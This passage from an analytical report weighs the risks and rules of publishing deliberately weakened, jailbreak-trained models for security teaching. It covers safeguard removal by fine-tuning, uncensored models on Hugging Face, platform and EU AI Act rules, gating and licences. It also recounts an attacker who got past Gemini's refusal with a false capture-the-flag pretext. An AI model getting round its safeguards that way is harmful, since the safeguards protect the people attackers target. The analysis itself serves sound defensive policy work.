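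An uncensored model can also be useful for one step in a longer process. Sokhansanj cites researchers who showed that someone could draft simple malware with an uncensored model and then improve it with a stronger, restricted one. A weak model could in principle provide such a first draft, which weakens the claim that a small model is harmless because it can't finish the job. But again, this doesn't show that releasing a weak model adds risk, because a misuser could get the draft from an existing uncensored model.

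### Reusable training data and the educational label

If the maker of a weakened model also publishes its training examples, someone can use them to weaken a larger model that knows more. People who make uncensored models often reuse data. Lin and colleagues found that, among models whose makers listed their training sets, each set had contributed to about five models on average, and the most popular to 87. Kereopa-Yorke's examples for Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B pair attacks with compliant answers, so they could be used this way even though that model is small.

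A weakened release would probably add little to existing uncensored models for now. According to research that Sokhansanj cites, one team needed only 100 examples to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused, and another removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Automated tools have since made the process easier. A training set of ordinary jailbreaks gives a misuser little that these tools don't. But a new method that worked on a model designed to resist tampering could be far more dangerous than the small model its maker used to demonstrate it.

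An educational label can help honest users by telling them what a model is for and what it might do, but it can also make a model that complies with almost anything look acceptable to a hosting company, an employer or a university. Both jailbreak-trained models that Featherless lists have a research purpose in their descriptions, but they would respond the same way under a different label. Nobody appears to have measured whether such labels make people less likely to report a model or platforms less likely to remove it.

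Attackers already use a similar pretence with commercial systems. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), described an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. When Gemini refused, the attacker claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, in which players attack practice systems to recover hidden strings, and Gemini then provided useful information. The attacker later used the same excuse for other tasks.

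Saying that a request is for a contest works as an excuse because it is often true. Students ask the same questions about practice systems that criminals ask about real ones, and a model can't verify which kind a user is working on. If Gemini refused every request that mentioned a contest, it would block many honest players.

The case is also relevant to how useful weakened models are to attackers. This attacker chose to deceive Gemini, on a service where Google could observe the conversation, even though free uncensored models were available. Gemini was probably better at the job. This is only one attacker, but the choice fits the view that people planning difficult attacks care more about how capable a model is than about whether it refuses requests.

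### Why size changes the answer

Safeguards hold back more knowledge in larger models. To estimate this, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's accuracy on the biology questions by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, so they scored below 0.05 regardless of size. With safeguards removed, some models complied with up to 95%. At that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model would score about 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95) and the 405-billion-parameter model about 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95).

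The small model's score overstates its ability, because a model that knew nothing could still score 0.24 by guessing and complying. The measure is also indirect, since its knowledge questions are harmless and a model that answers them correctly may still give poor instructions for something dangerous. The researchers tested only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but both showed the same pattern, which is what one would expect if safety training hides knowledge without deleting it.

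A developer who repeated Basileak's method on a much larger model could therefore release far more dangerous knowledge. Players would learn as much about false claims of authority from a small model that leaks a made-up password, provided it can follow the conversation. The larger model's extra knowledge mostly benefits people who want to use it for other purposes.

A model's size isn't a perfect guide to how much risk a weakened release adds. Newer small models can know more than older large ones, and a small model trained on specialist material may be dangerous in that subject. The added risk also depends on how readily the original model complied with dangerous requests. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama complied with many more of them than the others in its family, so removing its safeguards changed less than its size would suggest.

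No published test measures the marginal uplift of any of the three weakened models. A direct test would compare each one with the model it came from and with the best uncensored models that run on similar hardware. Experts would judge whether the answers were usable. For fraud and harassment, people could rate how convincing the messages were without knowing which model wrote them.

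## Rules and precautions for publishing a weakened model

The publisher of a small weakened model faces few binding rules. GitHub explicitly allows security research that others could misuse. Hugging Face bans models designed for attacks but hosts thousands that don't refuse harmful requests. The EU's AI Act puts almost no duties on someone who fine-tunes a small model. The harm a release can do therefore depends mainly on its maker's precautions. Limits on what the model knows stay with every copy, unlike conditions attached to the download, which are easy to lose.

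### Hugging Face's content policy

Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B and DV-LLM are both on Hugging Face, so their makers had to follow its content policy. The policy is dated April 2025 and was still in place in October 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record by ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors platforms' terms.

The clause that comes closest to covering weakened models, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The first ban doesn't fit a model designed to be a target, but the second could apply to Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B, which starts to answer a request for malware in its sample exchange.

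Before uploading a model, users must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas's summary applies this duty to all users, but its label for the clause mentions only Australian users. Kereopa-Yorke, whose speaker profile lists Melbourne, would have to comply either way. A sensible minimum would be to test how the finished model responds to requests for this material. Neither model card mentions such a test.

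Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend its maker's account, and the maker can complain or go to an outside dispute body. It can also act case by case against content outside its listed categories. ConductAtlas considers the clause that allows this vague about criteria and notice. Even a publisher who has read the policy closely therefore can't be certain that a model will stay up.

In practice, Hugging Face has removed little. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone has disabled the model's mechanism for refusing. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for "offensive cyber". It left up another GLM-5.3 without refusals from the same maker, and a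 different developer's version described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only the first.

Disabling refusals probably doesn't break the policy by itself, since thousands of models without refusals are still online. A teaching model is unlikely to be removed unless its maker advertises it for attacks. This is a guess based on one removal. If the rule did depend on advertising, makers could easily evade it by renaming their models.

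People in the field disagree about whether Hugging Face should be stricter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a program that removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the resulting model is just "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering finished models to everyone went a step further. His point also applies to weakened models, though less strongly when the model is small and similar ones are easy to find.

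Visitors can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion on the model's page. Reporting a dangerous ability may therefore draw attention to it. Leaving working examples out of the report would be safer.

### GitHub and the 2021 dispute over exploit code

GitHub's policy is clearer because GitHub has already had a public argument about exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. In March 2021, it removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Exchange, email server software made by GitHub's owner, Microsoft. GitHub said the code targeted a "recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited", according to Vumetric's *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit Code When Used in Active Attacks* (2021). The removal drew widespread criticism.

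Both positions had merit. Criminals were breaking into servers at the time, and working attack code could help more of them do it. But defenders use the same code to test repairs and train their tools to recognise the attack. GitHub's rules didn't clearly distinguish code stored for study from code being used in an attack.

In late April 2021, GitHub published draft policies on exploits and malware and asked for comments, saying it wanted clearer terms for security researchers (GitHub, *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, 2021). The final version, published in June, explicitly permitted dual-use projects, and GitHub acknowledged that people could have read the old wording as hostile to them (GitHub, *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021). GitHub kept the power to disrupt attacks in progress (The Hacker News, *GitHub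 Updates Policy to Remove Exploit*, 2021).

Under the current rule, GitHub assumes that people who publish dual-use research mean well. It bans direct support for unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", such as downtime or data loss. If attackers are abusing a project very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring people to log in. It removes a project only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where feasible, and lets the owner appeal.

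Kereopa-Yorke's course, which is on GitHub, fits this policy easily. A weakened model fits less well, because GitHub wrote the rule for exploits. An exploit loses much of its value once people install the patch, so a temporary restriction during an attack can help a lot. A model that writes scam messages doesn't become obsolete that way, and restricting its page for a month doesn't affect copies people already have. Fraud and harassment also aren't on GitHub's list of technical harms, though other rules or laws may cover them.

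GitHub recommends prominently describing what is harmful in a project and giving outsiders a way to report abuse to its owner. Both precautions are easy to take and would suit weakened models on any platform. Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B's card has the description, but its contact line still reads "To be added".

GitHub also treats npm, a registry from which programs install code, as a place for using software and not for research. The distinction matters for models too, because a programmer who loads a model by name may not see the warnings that a student would read on its page. Putting "vulnerable" in the name, as Kereopa-Yorke did, helps. Programs load Jake's model as "dv-llm-3b-sft-v0", which only people who know what the letters stand for would recognize as a warning.

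### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Offering a free download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, so a person who publishes a weakened model could worry that fine-tuning has made them a provider.

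According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The Commission set this threshold in its 2025 guidelines, and it was still in the FAQ in April 2026. Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

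*Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B* is an example of a small project that falls far below it. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. The model has 3.2 billion parameters, including the adapter. Training made three passes over 1,214 examples, each limited to 2,048 tokens.

- Tokens: 1,214 × 3 × 2,048 = about 7.5 million at most.
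- Operations: 6 × 3.2 billion × 7.5 million = about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ at most.

The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A third of that is 3.3 × 10²², about 230,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. The real ratio is probably higher. It would be about 480,000 if the examples averaged 1,000 tokens. Training an adapter also takes fewer operations than the formula assumes, because most of the parameters don't change. And if Alibaba used more than 10²³ operations to train the original model, the one-third threshold would be higher too.

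The European Commission's guidelines (2025) also describe an estimate based on hardware. If the graphics card had performed 50 trillion operations per second throughout its 12.4 hours of training, the total would be about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, still about 15,000 times too low. To reach the threshold by the first method, Kereopa-Yorke would have needed about 280 million full-length examples and more than 300 years on the same card.

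The compute test is a poor way to detect the removal of safeguards. It measures the amount of training rather than its effect, and training on as few as ten examples can undo a model's refusals. The amount of compute someone can use to weaken a model before becoming a provider also increases with the compute used to train the original. The limit is ten times higher for a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train than for one that took 10²³, although the larger model probably has more dangerous knowledge to expose.

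Compute may not be the deciding factor. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, reads the one-third mark as a rule of thumb. On this reading, what matters most is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market. The Commission presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose such a risk. Removing the safeguards from one of these might count as a significant change even if it took little compute. That would be hard to argue for a three-billion-parameter model that explains its own failures.

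The European Commission has been able to fine providers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act also exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from keeping technical documentation for regulators and appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, a provider must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and must make its weights public. Basileak's licence would meet the first condition, but DV-LLM would fail it because Jake forbids redistribution. None of the three models seems large enough for the exemption to matter. But a publisher who used enough compute in weakening a model to count as a provider would have more paperwork if they took the precaution of restricting access than if they released the model to everyone.

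### Laws on misuse and proposals from 2026

The European Commission says its guidelines cover only the AI Act. Other laws still apply to what people do with a weakened model. Someone who breaks into a company's computer can face prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the UK's Computer Misuse Act, whatever tool they used. Fraud, threats and child sexual abuse material are also crimes with or without AI. A student who may freely attack a private copy of Basileak still needs a bank's permission to attack its chatbot.

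These laws mostly punish the person who misuses the model. The Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to supply a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for one of the Act's computer crimes. A clear teaching purpose and harmless secrets would help a publisher show that they had no such belief, while advertising the model for attacks would make this harder to show.

Several American bills from late 2026 would regulate AI much more strictly, but they concern the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies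 and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, deals specifically with uncensored models or small fine-tuned ones. They could still limit the supply of such models, because if a regulator blocked the release of a powerful open-weight model, nobody outside the company could weaken it. But models that people have already downloaded would remain available.

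*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release weights according to demonstrated safety and the risks in context, instead of treating openness as always right or always wrong. This comes closer to suiting weakened models. But the maker of a weakened model can't cite refusals of harmful requests as evidence of safety, because they trained the model to fail. They would have to show instead that its answers add little to what people can already get, which nobody has tested for any of the three models.

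### Gated downloads and licences

The makers of the three models set quite different terms.

| Model | What people can download | Approval | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basileak | Full weights and a compressed version | None mentioned | Apache 2.0 | No production use, no real users or data, no bypassing of production safeguards |
| Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B | An adapter for Alibaba's model | None mentioned | Apache 2.0 | Education, research or authorised testing only, under supervision |
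| DV-LLM | Full weights | The maker must approve each request | Research use | No redistribution, no use as a general-purpose assistant |

Hugging Face calls a model gated if people have to request access to it. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that approval is automatic unless the author changes the setting, so anyone who shares a username and email address gets the files immediately. The author then has a list of who requested access but hasn't screened anyone. Under manual approval, the author decides on each request and can ask about the person's employer or purpose. The procedure doesn't include verifying the answers, so someone who lies convincingly can still get access.

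An author can withdraw someone's access at any time, but this only prevents further downloads. Authors can also block people in the EU, whom Hugging Face identifies by IP address. A VPN would probably get around this.

Ungated copies are a bigger problem. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user advised someone waiting for access to Meta's Llama models to look for ungated copies posted by another account, apparently only trying to help. A gate works best for an obscure model such as DV-LLM, which few people have a reason to copy and whose maker has few requests to review.

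Jake also keeps the collection of attack scans behind DV-LLM private, according to *dv-llm-3b-sft-v0*. This makes the examples harder for others to reuse on a more capable model, but it also makes DV-LLM harder to check. A publisher could make checking easier by letting a few independent testers see the data.

Licences mainly influence people who have something to lose. A hosting company that sold access to DV-LLM as a general-purpose assistant would be breaking Jake's terms, and its lawyers might notice the breach. A scammer working from a private computer has little reason to care, since Jake would have to find the scammer before enforcing the licence.

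Apache 2.0 provides even less protection, because it allows people to use, alter and sell the software for any purpose. Kereopa-Yorke's card adds that users agree to use the model only for education, research or authorised testing, but a user could reasonably point to the licence, which has no such limit. OWASP's list of uses to avoid has a similar problem. A publisher who wants binding limits needs to write them into the licence. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* recommends licences designed for responsible use, along with tags that warn visitors about a model's content.

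### Hosting the target instead of releasing it

A publisher can also keep the weights private and let people attack the model through a website, as Lakera does with Gandalf, so that players see only the responses. The publisher can limit the number of attempts, ban people who ask for help with fraud, and filter out anything the game doesn't need. If the model turns out to answer dangerous requests, the publisher can switch it off for everyone, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

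Hosting the model costs money, though, and players have to trust the publisher with what they type. The publisher also has to secure the server, as the exposed copies of DVWA showed, and should give the model no access to anything valuable. A determined player may still get harmful text past the filter, but can't download the model and train it further.

Hosting the model suits a beginners' game better than a tool for engineers. DV-LLM's users need a target that stays the same for months, and some want to examine its internal activity, which requires the weights. A company may also not want to send results from an unreleased filter to an outside server. For these users, a gated download of a small model is probably the better compromise.

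Offering a public download alongside a hosted version removes most of the protection that hosting provides. The page for *Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B* lists one application on Hugging Face that uses the model, but anyone can avoid that application's limits by downloading the adapter.

### Limiting what the model can give away

Harmless secrets cost the lesson almost nothing, but they protect only the intended exercise.

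Using a small model also limits how people can misuse it, though not for harassment or simple fraud. Jake lists DV-LLM's lack of ability as a design goal. A teacher can show how a false claim of authority works without a more capable model. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3, which is far more capable, produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of Anthropic's attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safeguards were gone.

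The remaining option is to start from a model whose developer left hazardous material out of the training data. Removing a model's refusals can't expose material it never learned. Kereopa-Yorke kept actual malware out of the fine-tuning examples, but that didn't affect what Alibaba's model had already learned from trillions of words of other text.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried this on a large scale by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026.

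Filtering training data may protect less against hacking than against dangers that depend on specific facts found in few places, such as an unusual laboratory method. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, so a model that understands how software works may reconstruct many attacks even if the developer removes descriptions of them.

In November, Stokel-Walker found an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face. Disabling the model's refusals wouldn't restore the material that Moonshot removed, but anyone who downloads it could paste a description of an attack into the prompt or fine-tune the model on similar material.

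Filtering information about attacks out of the training data makes a model less useful to defenders, because it becomes worse at recognising and explaining attacks. That matters for Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B, which has to describe how attacks work, although its explanations need to cover role-play and encodings, not malware. Basileak needs even less, since its players only have to persuade a samurai character to reveal a made-up secret. None of the three makers reports choosing a starting model because of what its developer had filtered out.
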